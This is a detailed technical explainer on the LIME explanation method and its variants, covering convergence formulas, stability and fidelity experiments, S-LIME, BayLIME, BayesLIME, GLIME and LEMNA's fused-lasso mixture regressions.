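| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

LIME gives a sample less weight the further it is from the original. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so a text with only one word left counts as much as a text with one word missing. Kernel SHAP is therefore not local in LIME's sense. It divides up the whole difference between the model's output on the original and its output on the empty input, much as integrated gradients does with an input and its baseline.

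According to Lundberg and Lee, LIME's kernel is a heuristic choice that violates local accuracy, consistency or both. The two-word example violates local accuracy at $w = 0.1$, where the coefficients add up to 1.82 although deleting both words lowers the output by only 1. An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), described LIME's published examples as approximations of Shapley-type values under a different weighting.

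To test whether this matters to people, Lundberg and Lee gave 30 participants a sickness score that was 2 if a patient had both fever and cough, 5 if the patient had only one of them, and 0 otherwise. The participants had to divide the score of a patient with both symptoms between fever and cough. Their most common answer was much closer to the Shapley values, which are 1 for each symptom, than to LIME's values.

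LIME's regression shows why this case is difficult. The score equals $5z_1 + 5z_2 - 8z_1z_2$, so under the weights of the two-word example each symptom has the coefficient $5 - 8/(1+w)$. This is 1 at $w = 1$, zero at $w = 0.6$ and −2.3 at $w = 0.1$, so fever appears to raise the score with a wide kernel and lower it with a narrow one. Both results are true of the score, because fever adds 5 for a healthy person but subtracts 3 for someone who already has a cough. The participants' answers are evidence about how people share credit, but a doctor who wants to know what would happen if the fever went away needs the negative number.

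Kernel SHAP removes the choice of kernel width, but it has the same limitation as any linear surrogate. The classifier that requires both words and the one that requires only one of them give each word the same Shapley value, 0.5. Kernel SHAP also needs a way to represent missing components. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial input as the model's average output given the known components, but they approximate this average by treating the components as independent, so the perturbed inputs can still be off-distribution.

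### What the coefficients converge to

LIME fits its linear model to a random selection of the possible samples, so its coefficients vary between runs. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients converge to fixed limits. Damien Garreau derived formulas for these limits, with Ulrike von Luxburg for tabular data and with Dina Mardaoui for text and images. The formulas can be used to check LIME against simple models whose workings are already known.

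The limit is easiest to read for images when the kernel is very wide. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the coefficient of patch $j$ is then

$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the random copies. Since LIME keeps each patch with probability one half, this equals the average output with the patch present minus the average output with it absent. When the shape detector's shape extends over two patches, each of them gets 0.5, the same as each word in the two-word example at $w = 1$.

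The limits are also linear in the model, so if a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of theirs. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the ridge penalty.

Mardaoui and Garreau use this property to analyse decision trees that test for the presence of words. Their basic building block is a rule that outputs 1 if a text contains all of $p$ particular words. For a long text and a wide kernel, their formulas give each of these words a coefficient of about

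$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

and all other words a coefficient near zero. This is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for three. The corresponding values for image patches are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The difference comes from the sampling rules, since the text version produces more copies in which nearly all the words are still present.

One of Mardaoui and Garreau's trees outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". In terms of the binary variables, this is $z_1 + z_2z_3 - z_1z_2z_3$. Adding LIME's coefficients for the three terms gives about $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ for "food" and $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ for each of the other words. They ran LIME 100 times at its default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, and the results agreed with their exact formulas. LIME identifies the right words and ranks them sensibly, but the coefficients alone don't show that "about"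 has no effect without "everything".

When LIME explains a linear model of text, the theoretical coefficient of each word is approximately 1.36 times the product of the word's weight in the model and its TF-IDF score in the text. Because this factor is the same for every word, LIME ranks the words in the same order as these products.

The theorems guarantee convergence only when the number of samples is enormous. For images, the sufficient number grows with $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$. With $d = 72$ patches and the default width $\nu = 0.25$, this factor alone exceeds $10^{40}$, whereas the software draws 1,000 samples. But in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments with simple detectors and linear models, 1,000 samples were enough for the coefficients to agree well with the formulas. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, so it is a poor guide to how many samples a particular network requires.

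### When a feature that matters gets zero weight

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg study a linear model of a table, $f(x) = a^\top x + b$, with quartile bins and samples from a normal distribution. They weight each sample by the distance between the actual numbers instead of between the binary vectors. The limiting coefficient is the slope $a_j$ multiplied by a factor that depends on the bin, the input and the kernel width. Their formula for this factor is equivalent to a difference between two averages:

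$$\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{in}} - \bar{x}_j^{\,\text{out}}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of feature $j$ over the samples in the same bin as the input, and $\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{out}}$ is the average over all other samples.

If the model ignores a feature, the feature's slope and coefficient are both zero, which is desirable. But the factor relating slope to coefficient differs between features, which distorts comparisons. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, whose two slopes are equally steep, and found coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. They conclude that users should not take the size of the coefficients too seriously.

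The factor can also be zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width in the same example from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ became zero while that of $x_1$ did not. The explanation therefore omitted $x_2$, even though the feature mattered to the model as much as before.

The kernel width can change the sign of a feature's coefficient. For example, if a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an input of 0.6 falls in the quartile bin from 0 to 0.67. The weighted samples are centred at the input when the kernel is very narrow, and their centre moves towards the training mean of 0 as the kernel widens. At a width of 0.88, the centre reaches the middle of the bin, 0.337, and the feature's weighted averages inside and outside the bin are equal. The formula in *Explaining the Explainer* then gives a coefficient of zero. It gives 0.43 times the model's slope for an infinitely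 wide kernel, 0.05 times at a width of 1 and −0.10 times at 0.7. At 0.7, a feature that raises the output therefore appears to lower it.

By default, the software measures distance between the binary vectors, so the kernel width has no such effect on a linear model. The two averages can still be equal because of where the bins lie, as they were for the car whose speed was in the middle of three bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, which closely follows the default software, confirms that LIME ignores features the model doesn't use, but also finds artifacts when the model has sharp thresholds or narrow peaks.

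For a linear model of an image, with weight $\lambda_u$ on pixel $u$, Garreau and Mardaoui obtain

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in patch $j$, $\xi_u$ is the original value and $\bar\xi_u$ its replacement. The kernel width does not appear. With the default fill, even a patch that is far from uniform can therefore receive zero. If a model measures the brightness of the sky by adding up its pixel values, replacing a patch with its average leaves the sum unchanged, however strongly the clouds contrast with the blue. A black fill would avoid this, but patches that are already black would then receive zero instead.

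Changing the kernel width can also reverse the sign of a coefficient for text. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document against the width and found that it was negative near 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which includes the default of 0.25. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. A very narrow kernel does not solve the problem for tabular data, because almost all of the weight then falls on samples in the same bins as the input. These samples have identical binary vectors, so the regression can only fit a constant.

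### The connection with gradients

Many of these difficulties come from the binary components. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) analyses C-LIME, a variant for continuous inputs that doesn't use them. C-LIME draws samples $a$ from a normal distribution centred on the input, weights them equally and fits a linear model directly to their values. It needs no proximity kernel because most of the samples are already close to the input, and the spread of the distribution replaces the kernel width.

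They compare it with SmoothGrad, a white-box method that adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. If both methods use the same normal distribution, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, they have the same expected result:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

The right-hand side is the standard formula for the slopes of a linear regression. These slopes equal the average gradient by Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions. An analyst who can only query a network can therefore estimate a smoothed version of its gradients.

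The lemma requires a function without jumps, which excludes some policies, such as the car that brakes whenever its speed exceeds 60. The car's output is flat on either side of the threshold, so the gradient is zero at practically every noisy copy and SmoothGrad returns zero. C-LIME's regression captures the jump. With a spread of 10, it gives a slope of 0.029 per unit of speed at a speed of 52 and 0.015 at 74, whereas LIME with quartile bins gave both states the same weight.

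Agarwal and colleagues also prove that C-LIME's expected explanation changes gradually with the input. If the gradient never exceeds $\nabla f_{\max}$ and the noise has spread $\sigma$, moving the input by a distance $\delta$ changes the expected explanation by at most $\delta\,\nabla f_{\max}/(2\sigma)$. For example, if the maximum gradient and the spread are both 1, a move of 0.1 changes it by at most 0.05. More noise makes the explanation steadier but also makes it describe a larger region. The guarantee does not extend to the default version of LIME for tables, where the explanation can change abruptly when an input crosses the edge of a bin.

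Experiments tested the theory on small neural networks trained on simulated data and on data about company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. The explanations from C-LIME and SmoothGrad were close to each other with about 100 samples, far fewer than the theory requires. SmoothGrad needed fewer samples than C-LIME to become stable. The inputs had at most 15 features, so the results are weak evidence about images or long sequences.

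LIME for images has a similar connection with integrated gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear models suggests that, for other networks, LIME's coefficient for each patch can be approximated by summing the integrated gradients within that patch, with the fully replaced image as the baseline.

The researchers tested the approximation by comparing the five highest-ranked patches from each method on 1,000 images per dataset. They measured agreement as the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either list. A random choice would score about 0.05. For small images, agreement was 0.99 with a network of one hidden layer and 0.71 with a network of 12 layers. For photographs, it was 0.43 with MobileNetV2 and 0.35 with InceptionV3, which means the lists shared two or three of their five patches. The coefficients differed considerably even when the rankings overlapped.

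The approximation takes 20 gradient computations, compared with LIME's 1,000 queries. For a small, smooth network, an analyst who can compute gradients could therefore find nearly the same patches much faster. For the larger networks, the two methods often highlight different patches, and this comparison cannot show which is closer to what the network does.

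## How faithful and how stable LIME's explanations are

Garreau's formulas describe what LIME does with simple models. For larger models, researchers have had to test by experiment whether the explanations are faithful and whether they are stable, meaning a second run would give the same result. A stable method isn't necessarily faithful. For example, one that always highlighted the first three words of a review would be stable but reveal nothing about the classifier. Stability still matters, because if two runs contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

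### Recovering the words a classifier uses

Ribeiro and colleagues tested fidelity in 2016 on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They trained two classifiers that people can read directly, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, and limited both to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words each prediction used. They then used each explanation method to pick ten words and calculated its recall, the proportion of the words used by the classifier that appeared in the explanation.

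LIME's recall was over 90 percent for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. Another method, Parzen, approximates the classifier over the whole dataset with a smooth function and takes the gradient at the review being explained. Its recall was low, probably because a single approximation rarely fits well everywhere. A greedy method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees. Removing one word often doesn't change a tree's prediction, as with the classifier for which either of two words was enough. LIME removes many words at once, so some of its samples lack both words.

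Recall does not penalise irrelevant words. If the tree used only four words for a review, a ten-word explanation could include those four plus six others and still score 100 percent. The test also ignores the size and sign of the weights. Above all, the two classifiers were simple enough to understand without LIME, so the result is only weak evidence about deep networks.

### Simulated users

The next experiment used some classifiers that are harder to interpret, including a support vector machine and a random forest of 1,000 trees. The forest received each review as the average of its word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words.

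Ribeiro and colleagues randomly labeled a quarter of the features untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing these features from the review changed it. A simulated user, who saw only the explanation, removed the same features from the surrogate model and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's output changed. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the trustworthy predictions and has a maximum of 100.

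| Classifier | Books: LIME | Books: Parzen | Books: greedy | DVDs: LIME | DVDs: Parzen | DVDs: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.6 | 84.0 | 53.7 | 96.6 | 87.0 | 52.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.5 | 87.6 | 47.4 | 91.8 | 81.7 | 58.1 |
| Random forest | 96.2 | 94.3 | 45.0 | 96.1 | 94.2 | 46.6 |
| Support vector machine | 96.7 | 92.3 | 53.3 | 95.6 | 87.3 | 55.1 |

LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7, and Parzen between 81.7 and 94.3. LIME's lead was smallest on the random forest, at 1.9 points on both datasets.

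The greedy method scored low partly because of the rule its simulated user followed. The method gives no weights, so the user distrusted every prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy feature. A random list of ten features contains at least one untrustworthy feature with probability $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94 percent, so a user who applies this rule to random explanations rejects almost every prediction. Random explanations scored only 14 to 15.

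The test also suits LIME, because it defines trust by how the prediction changes when words are removed, and LIME fits its surrogate to texts with words removed. The high scores show that the surrogate can predict the effect of deleting a group of words. They also come from a carefully tuned LIME, with 15,000 samples per explanation and settings chosen by cross-validation.

Another simulation tested whether explanations help users choose between models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that correlated with the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. A simulated user marked any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations as untrustworthy and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy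 predictions. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method. LIME did best when SP-LIME selected the predictions to show, especially when the user saw only a few.

### People choosing and repairing classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME with people. They trained two support vector machines to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One learned from the original posts and the other from posts stripped of many features that would not generalise, such as email headers. To find out which generalised better, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

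| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. Explanations of that classifier's predictions included words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data support the explanations, since "Posting" appears in 22 percent of the examples, and 99 percent of those are about atheism.

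Crowd workers without machine learning expertise saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six documents. Each explanation had at most six words, and the workers had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. Each combination of explanation method and document selection had 100 workers. Most workers chose correctly in every condition, including those who saw greedy explanations, so part of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable explanation. LIME still did better than the greedy method, and selecting documents with SP-LIME did better than selecting them at random.

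Other crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people edited it in the first round. In each of the next two rounds, five more people edited each classifier from the previous round, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. With SP-LIME, a sequence of three rounds removed an average of 200 words and took about 11 minutes of work. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the workers knew those pages existed.

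In the best-known of the 2016 experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

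The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, two of them wrong, and said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
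|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that LIME can help people notice an obvious fault. However, no control group answered the questions twice without explanations, so a second look at the photographs may have caused some of the change. In addition, every participant saw a bad classifier, so the study cannot show whether LIME's explanations would lead people to distrust a good one.

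### How far repeated runs disagree

None of these experiments measured whether LIME gives the same explanation when run twice on the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that the method is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the proximity kernel weights the samples. Weighting limits the influence of distant copies, which a linear model may fit badly, but it also leaves fewer samples that substantially affect the fit, making the coefficients less certain.

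A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted samples that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the weight of sample $i$. Suppose an input has 20 components, LIME flips a fair coin for each, and a copy that lacks $k$ of them has weight $e^{-k}$. This is the Euclidean version of the kernel with a width of 1. On average, 1,000 samples are then worth about 21 equally weighted ones, barely enough to estimate 20 coefficients and an intercept. With the software's default settings for images, the weights are so similar that this loss is small, but for the same reason the weighting does little to reduce noise.

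Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations of the same prediction vary. They trained a random forest to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements, then ran LIME on one prediction 100 times, with 1,000 samples each time. Only three features appeared in the top five in every run, and their order varied between runs.

To compare runs, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. For the single top feature, the average index is the proportion of pairs of runs that agree on it. Two lists of five score 0.67 if they share four features, 0.25 if they share two and 0.11 if they share one. The table shows averages over 20 repeated explanations of individual inputs. The last two rows are for a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements recorded over 24 hours.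 LIME treats these as 600 separate features.

| Model explained | LIME: top feature | LIME: top five | S-LIME: top feature | S-LIME: top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, tumours | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Small neural network, tumours | 0.73 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Support vector machine, tumours | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent network, first patient | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
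| Recurrent network, second patient | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

For the second patient, two runs of LIME ranked the same feature as most important less than a third of the time, and their lists of five features typically shared only one or two. A doctor who ran LIME once could not have known that the results varied this much.

Some of these inputs were harder than usual. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on 50 randomly chosen tumours, LIME's average index for the random forest was 0.90 for the top feature and 0.80 for the top five. On 50 sepsis patients, LIME remained much less stable. The experiments also used 1,000 samples, whereas the software's default for tables is 5,000. Using the default would reduce the random spread of the coefficients by a factor of about 2.2, but that might not be enough to separate features of nearly equal importance.

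A test function with known slopes shows how such near-ties make results vary between runs. At the point that Zhou and colleagues chose, the function's slopes along its five inputs are 18, about 11, about 11, 5.2 and 5. Repeated runs always selected the same top feature, the same top three and the same five. The selections differed only for the top two and the top four, where the list has room for only one of two nearly equal inputs. This variation does little harm if the user knows about the near-tie.

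The lasso, which LIME uses to select components, also contributes to the problem. Zhou and colleagues applied it to the formula $t = x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, with independent inputs and no noise. Ordinary least squares would recover the three coefficients exactly. But in about 20 percent of runs with 1,000 samples, the lasso selected $x_3$ before $x_2$ because of chance correlations in the samples. In those runs, an explanation limited to two features would have left out $x_2$ instead of $x_3$, even though $x_2$ has the larger coefficient.

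### Choosing the number of samples with a statistical test

S-LIME, Zhou and colleagues' repair, keeps LIME's surrogate and checks each selection before accepting it. At each step, the next feature to enter the lasso's model is the one that correlates most strongly with the part of the output still unexplained. S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates, whose correlations are $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$, and accepts the leader only if

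$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat v}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $\hat v$ is the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample, and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5 percent chance of error. The factor of 2 appears because the goal is to determine whether a fresh set of samples, which has its own random variation, would give the same order.

If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many samples would make a gap of this size convincing:

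$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p}}\right)^2$$

where $Z_p$ is the value that the current gap reaches. For example, if 1,000 samples give $Z_p = 0.5$, S-LIME needs about 10,800. It then draws a new set of samples and starts again.

If two features were equally important, the algorithm would never stop, so the user sets an upper limit on the number of samples. Zhou and colleagues allowed 10,000 samples for the random forest and the small neural network, and 100,000 for the support vector machine and the recurrent network. The improvement in the table therefore took up to 100 times as many queries as the LIME runs.

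The test controls only the randomness of sampling. It doesn't check whether the kernel width is suitable or whether a linear model can describe the network. Zhou and colleagues warn that a local linear model with a few features might not suit a recurrent network trained on time-series data. In that case, S-LIME would produce a poor explanation consistently.

An alternative is DLIME, a deterministic variant that removes the randomness. It groups the training data into clusters and fits the surrogate to real examples near the input instead of randomly altered copies of it. Zhou and colleagues object that DLIME requires access to the training data and that there may be few real examples near the input.

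### Bayesian versions of the regression

Two Bayesian variants with confusingly similar names treat the coefficients as uncertain quantities. BayLIME, introduced by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, uses prior knowledge to steady the explanation. With a single feature and equal sample weights $w$, its coefficient is approximately

$$\beta = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat\beta$$

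where $\mu_0$ is the coefficient expected in advance, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from the $n$ new samples, $\lambda$ expresses confidence in the prior, and $\alpha$ is the precision of the samples. Suppose that $\lambda = 20$, $\alpha = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, and that the prior value is 0.1 while the samples suggest 0.4. With 100 samples, the prior has a weight of 29 percent and BayLIME reports 0.31. With 1,000 samples, the prior has a weight of 4 percent and the result is 0.39.

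The prior is the same in every run, so it reduces the variation between runs. This matters most when queries are slow. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a 20-second limit for explaining an image left time for only about 100 samples, and three runs of LIME gave noticeably different results. In tests on house prices, the rankings from 200 repeated explanations agreed poorly when LIME used fewer than about 200 samples. BayLIME was more consistent and less sensitive to the kernel width when it had an informative prior. Without an informative prior, it was no more consistent than LIME.

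The benefit therefore depends on where the prior comes from. Zhao and colleagues took it from explanations of similar inputs, from a tool that searches for hidden faults in a network, or from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside an image network to find the regions that matter. BayLIME is no longer a black-box method when it uses Grad-CAM. The researchers concede that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". Agreement between runs would then give the user unwarranted confidence.

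BayesLIME, described in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), adds an estimate of uncertainty to LIME's coefficients. It models the network's output for a perturbed sample as the surrogate's prediction plus a random error, with larger errors allowed for distant samples. For the same samples and kernel, the most likely coefficients are the same as LIME's. Each coefficient also gets a credible interval, a range that contains it with a stated probability under this model.

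In an example about criminal defendants, LIME's explanations with 100 and with 2,000 samples contradicted each other. With 100 samples, the intervals overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important, but with 2,000 they were narrow enough to identify one.

The intervals also allow a user to estimate the cost of a more certain explanation. After a small trial with $S$ samples, the number of additional samples required is

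$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,\bigl[W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\bigr]^2} - S$$

where $s^2$ is the surrogate's weighted squared error, $\bar\pi$ is the average sample weight, $W$ is the interval width the user will accept, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With $s^2 = 0.1$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and $W = 0.1$, the total is about 307 samples. Halving $W$ raises it to about 1,229. Certainty becomes expensive quickly, especially when the surrogate fits badly.

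Slack and colleagues also choose new samples where the surrogate is least certain of the network's output, which they say produces explanations up to twice as fast. They report that their explanations were on average 53 percent more stable than LIME's and SHAP's.

BayesLIME separates uncertainty about the coefficients from the error of the linear fit. As the number of samples grows, the uncertainty shrinks to zero, while the error term approaches the mismatch between the network and the best available linear model. For the classifier that requires both "not" and "worth", BayesLIME would eventually report very narrow intervals around both coefficients and a substantial remaining error. From the narrow intervals alone, a user could conclude only that another run would give the same answer.

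### Sampling near the input

LIME wastes samples when it draws them far from the input and then gives them almost no weight, a problem that GLIME addresses. In the example with 20 components, the average weight is about 0.0005, so 1,000 samples have a total weight of about 0.5. The ridge penalty of 1 then outweighs the data and pulls the coefficients towards zero.

*GLIME* (2023) proves a bound on the number of samples that is enough for LIME's coefficients to settle when it flips a coin for each of $d$ components. The bound grows with

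$$d^5\, 2^{4d}\, e^{4/\sigma^2}$$

For 20 components, the middle factor alone is about $10^{24}$. Both this bound and Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for images are worst-case guarantees. Theirs has no factor that grows exponentially with the number of components, but they analysed LIME without the ridge penalty.

GLIME instead draws the samples from a distribution concentrated around the input. In the example, it could remove each component with a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.5 and weight all copies equally. With this probability, which is exactly $e^{-1}/(1 + e^{-1})$, the chance of drawing each copy is proportional to its old weight. Apart from the penalty, the regression therefore has the same target as before, but all 1,000 samples now contribute fully. A typical copy also looks more like the original, because it lacks about five of the 20 components instead of ten.

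The user still has to decide how far from the input to sample, but now does so by setting the probability of removing a component instead of the kernel width. This choice can change the explanation just as much.

### Known triggers and disagreeing methods

More samples and better sampling make LIME's explanations more stable, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Testing faithfulness directly on a deep network requires a behaviour whose cause is known. Zhao and colleagues used traffic-sign recognition networks trained to misclassify any image containing a small trigger pattern. A faithful explanation of such a mistake should highlight the trigger.

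The score is the area where the highlighted region and the trigger overlap, divided by the total area the two cover together. Neural Cleanse, the tool in the last row, tries to reconstruct triggers by analysing the network.

| Method | Overlap with BadNet trigger | Overlap with TrojanAttack trigger |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.000 | 0.150 |

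LIME and BayLIME each highlighted as many pixels as the trigger contained, so LIME's scores correspond to finding roughly 56 and 75 percent of the trigger. LIME therefore highlighted the right part of the image but also many irrelevant pixels. BayLIME, which used Neural Cleanse's results as its prior, improved on LIME only slightly. These are stronger tests of fidelity on deep networks than the 2016 recall test, although a compact trigger that decides the output on its own is probably easier to find than the many interacting features behind an ordinary prediction.

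For ordinary images, there is no known correct explanation to check against, and methods often disagree. LIME and integrated gradients shared only two or three of their top five patches for two large image networks. Both methods may still be right, because LIME with an average-colour fill and integrated gradients with a black baseline compare the image with different alternatives, and a patch may matter in one comparison but not in the other. Methods can also agree and be wrong. If two methods both black out parts of an image, the same unnatural inputs may distort both results.

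Researchers often try to measure faithfulness with deletion tests or insertion tests, which add the highest-ranked parts one at a time and measure how quickly the network's output rises. On these tests, Zhao and colleagues found that BayLIME with a Grad-CAM prior did better than LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM alone when it used about 100 to 400 samples. With more samples, the differences between BayLIME, LIME and SHAP shrank. Slack and colleagues caution that common measures of fidelity depend heavily on how the explanation method alters its inputs. A high score may therefore mean only that the explanation and the test remove parts in the same way.

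Explanations can also differ because the models themselves differ. Zhou and colleagues found that S-LIME selected different features for a support vector machine and a neural network on the tumour data, although both models were over 90 percent accurate. Both explanations could be correct, because two models can reach the same diagnosis from different measurements. An analyst who compares explanation methods must therefore apply them to the same model.

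Someone who wants to mislead an analyst can build a model whose LIME explanations hide what the model relies on.

### The state of evaluation in 2025

By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper. Knab, Marton and colleagues surveyed LIME's variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) and sorted them by the problems they address. Of the 48 techniques in their table, 20 aim to improve stability and 23 aim to improve fidelity, with 11 in both groups. Some replace the linear surrogate with trees or quadratic models. Others, such as OptiLIME, choose the kernel width automatically to balance stability against fidelity.

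It is hard to tell which of these variants works best. Knab and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating them, and code was unavailable for about half. Many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME, which has well-known faults, so they don't show whether it improves on earlier variants. When researchers include another variant, they often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because the code for both is public. User studies also differ in their size and tasks.

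Papers also often report only some of the relevant measures, which can hide a repair's drawbacks. A report of S-LIME's gain in stability, for example, is incomplete without the number of queries it makes. Knab and colleagues recommend a common evaluation framework for LIME and distinguish two easily confused tests. Consistency means that repeated runs on the same input agree, while continuity means that slightly different inputs receive similar explanations. A variant can pass the first test and fail the second. With unlimited samples, LIME for tables would be consistent, but its explanation could still jump when an input crosses the edge of a bin.

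The survey also describes attempts to improve LIME's components. DSEG-LIME, by Knab and two colleagues, divides images into objects outlined by Segment Anything, a large pretrained model, instead of grouping pixels by colour and position. Knab and colleagues suggest that language models could propose more natural variations of a text. Either approach could give LIME more meaningful parts to remove, but the explanation would then depend on a second neural network whose errors are hard to detect.

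## How LEMNA fits a mixture of regressions to a sequence model

LEMNA replaces LIME's single linear surrogate with several linear regressions and uses one of them as the explanation. S-LIME, BayLIME, BayesLIME and GLIME all keep the single linear surrogate and change how LIME draws its samples or fits the surrogate.

### From a byte sequence to an explanation

Guo and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the recurrent network that finds function starts in compiled programs. The network receives up to 200 bytes and outputs the probability that a function starts at each one. For the sequence `90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c`, the probability is 0.99 at `83` and 0.01 at every other byte. On Intel-type processors, `90` is an instruction that does nothing, and compilers often insert it as padding between functions.

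To explain the 0.99, LEMNA takes these steps:

1. Make $N = 500$ altered copies of the sequence by blanking out random sets of bytes, as LIME does with words.
2. Query the network on each copy and record the probability that a function starts at the chosen position.
3. Fit a mixture of $K = 6$ linear regressions to the results, under a constraint on neighbouring coefficients.
4. Choose the regression that best approximates the network near the original sequence.
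5. Rank the bytes by their coefficients in that regression and report the top few.

In the example, LEMNA picks out the `90` before `83` as the most important reason for the output. Each explanation took about 10 seconds, and Guo and colleagues explained 25,040 sequences in about two and a half hours using 30 parallel threads.

To explain several classes, LEMNA fits a separate mixture for each. A joint mixture for $L$ classes would need $L$ times as many regression coefficients, plus $L^2$ variance terms for each of its $K$ components. Guo and colleagues expected both approaches to approximate the network equally well and chose separate mixtures because they need less computation.

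LEMNA's objective weights every copy equally, with no counterpart to LIME's proximity kernel, so only the sampling and the choice of regression in step 4 make the explanation local. The copies can also be off-distribution because zero is a valid byte value. If LEMNA blanks a byte by setting it to zero, the network receives different program code instead of code with a gap.

### Holding neighbouring coefficients together

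The constraint on neighbouring coefficients is the fused lasso. For a single regression with $M$ features, LEMNA minimises the squared error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \beta \cdot x_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_j - \beta_{j-1}| \le S$$

where $x_i$ is a perturbed sample, $y_i$ is the network's output for it, and $S$ is a threshold chosen by the user. The sum adds up the jumps between each coefficient and the next. With a small $S$, the coefficients can jump only rarely or by small amounts, so they form blocks of equal or nearly equal values.

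Suppose a classifier labels the text "not worth the price, cool effects" as negative. The table shows two made-up sets of coefficients for that label.

| | not | worth | the | price | cool | effects | Sum of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate words | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Grouped words | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

Both sets add up to 0.7 for the complete text. With the first, LEMNA would highlight only "not", which explains little because "not" also occurs in phrases such as "not bad". With the second, it would highlight the phrase "not worth the price". The constraint allows only the second set when $S = 0.25$.

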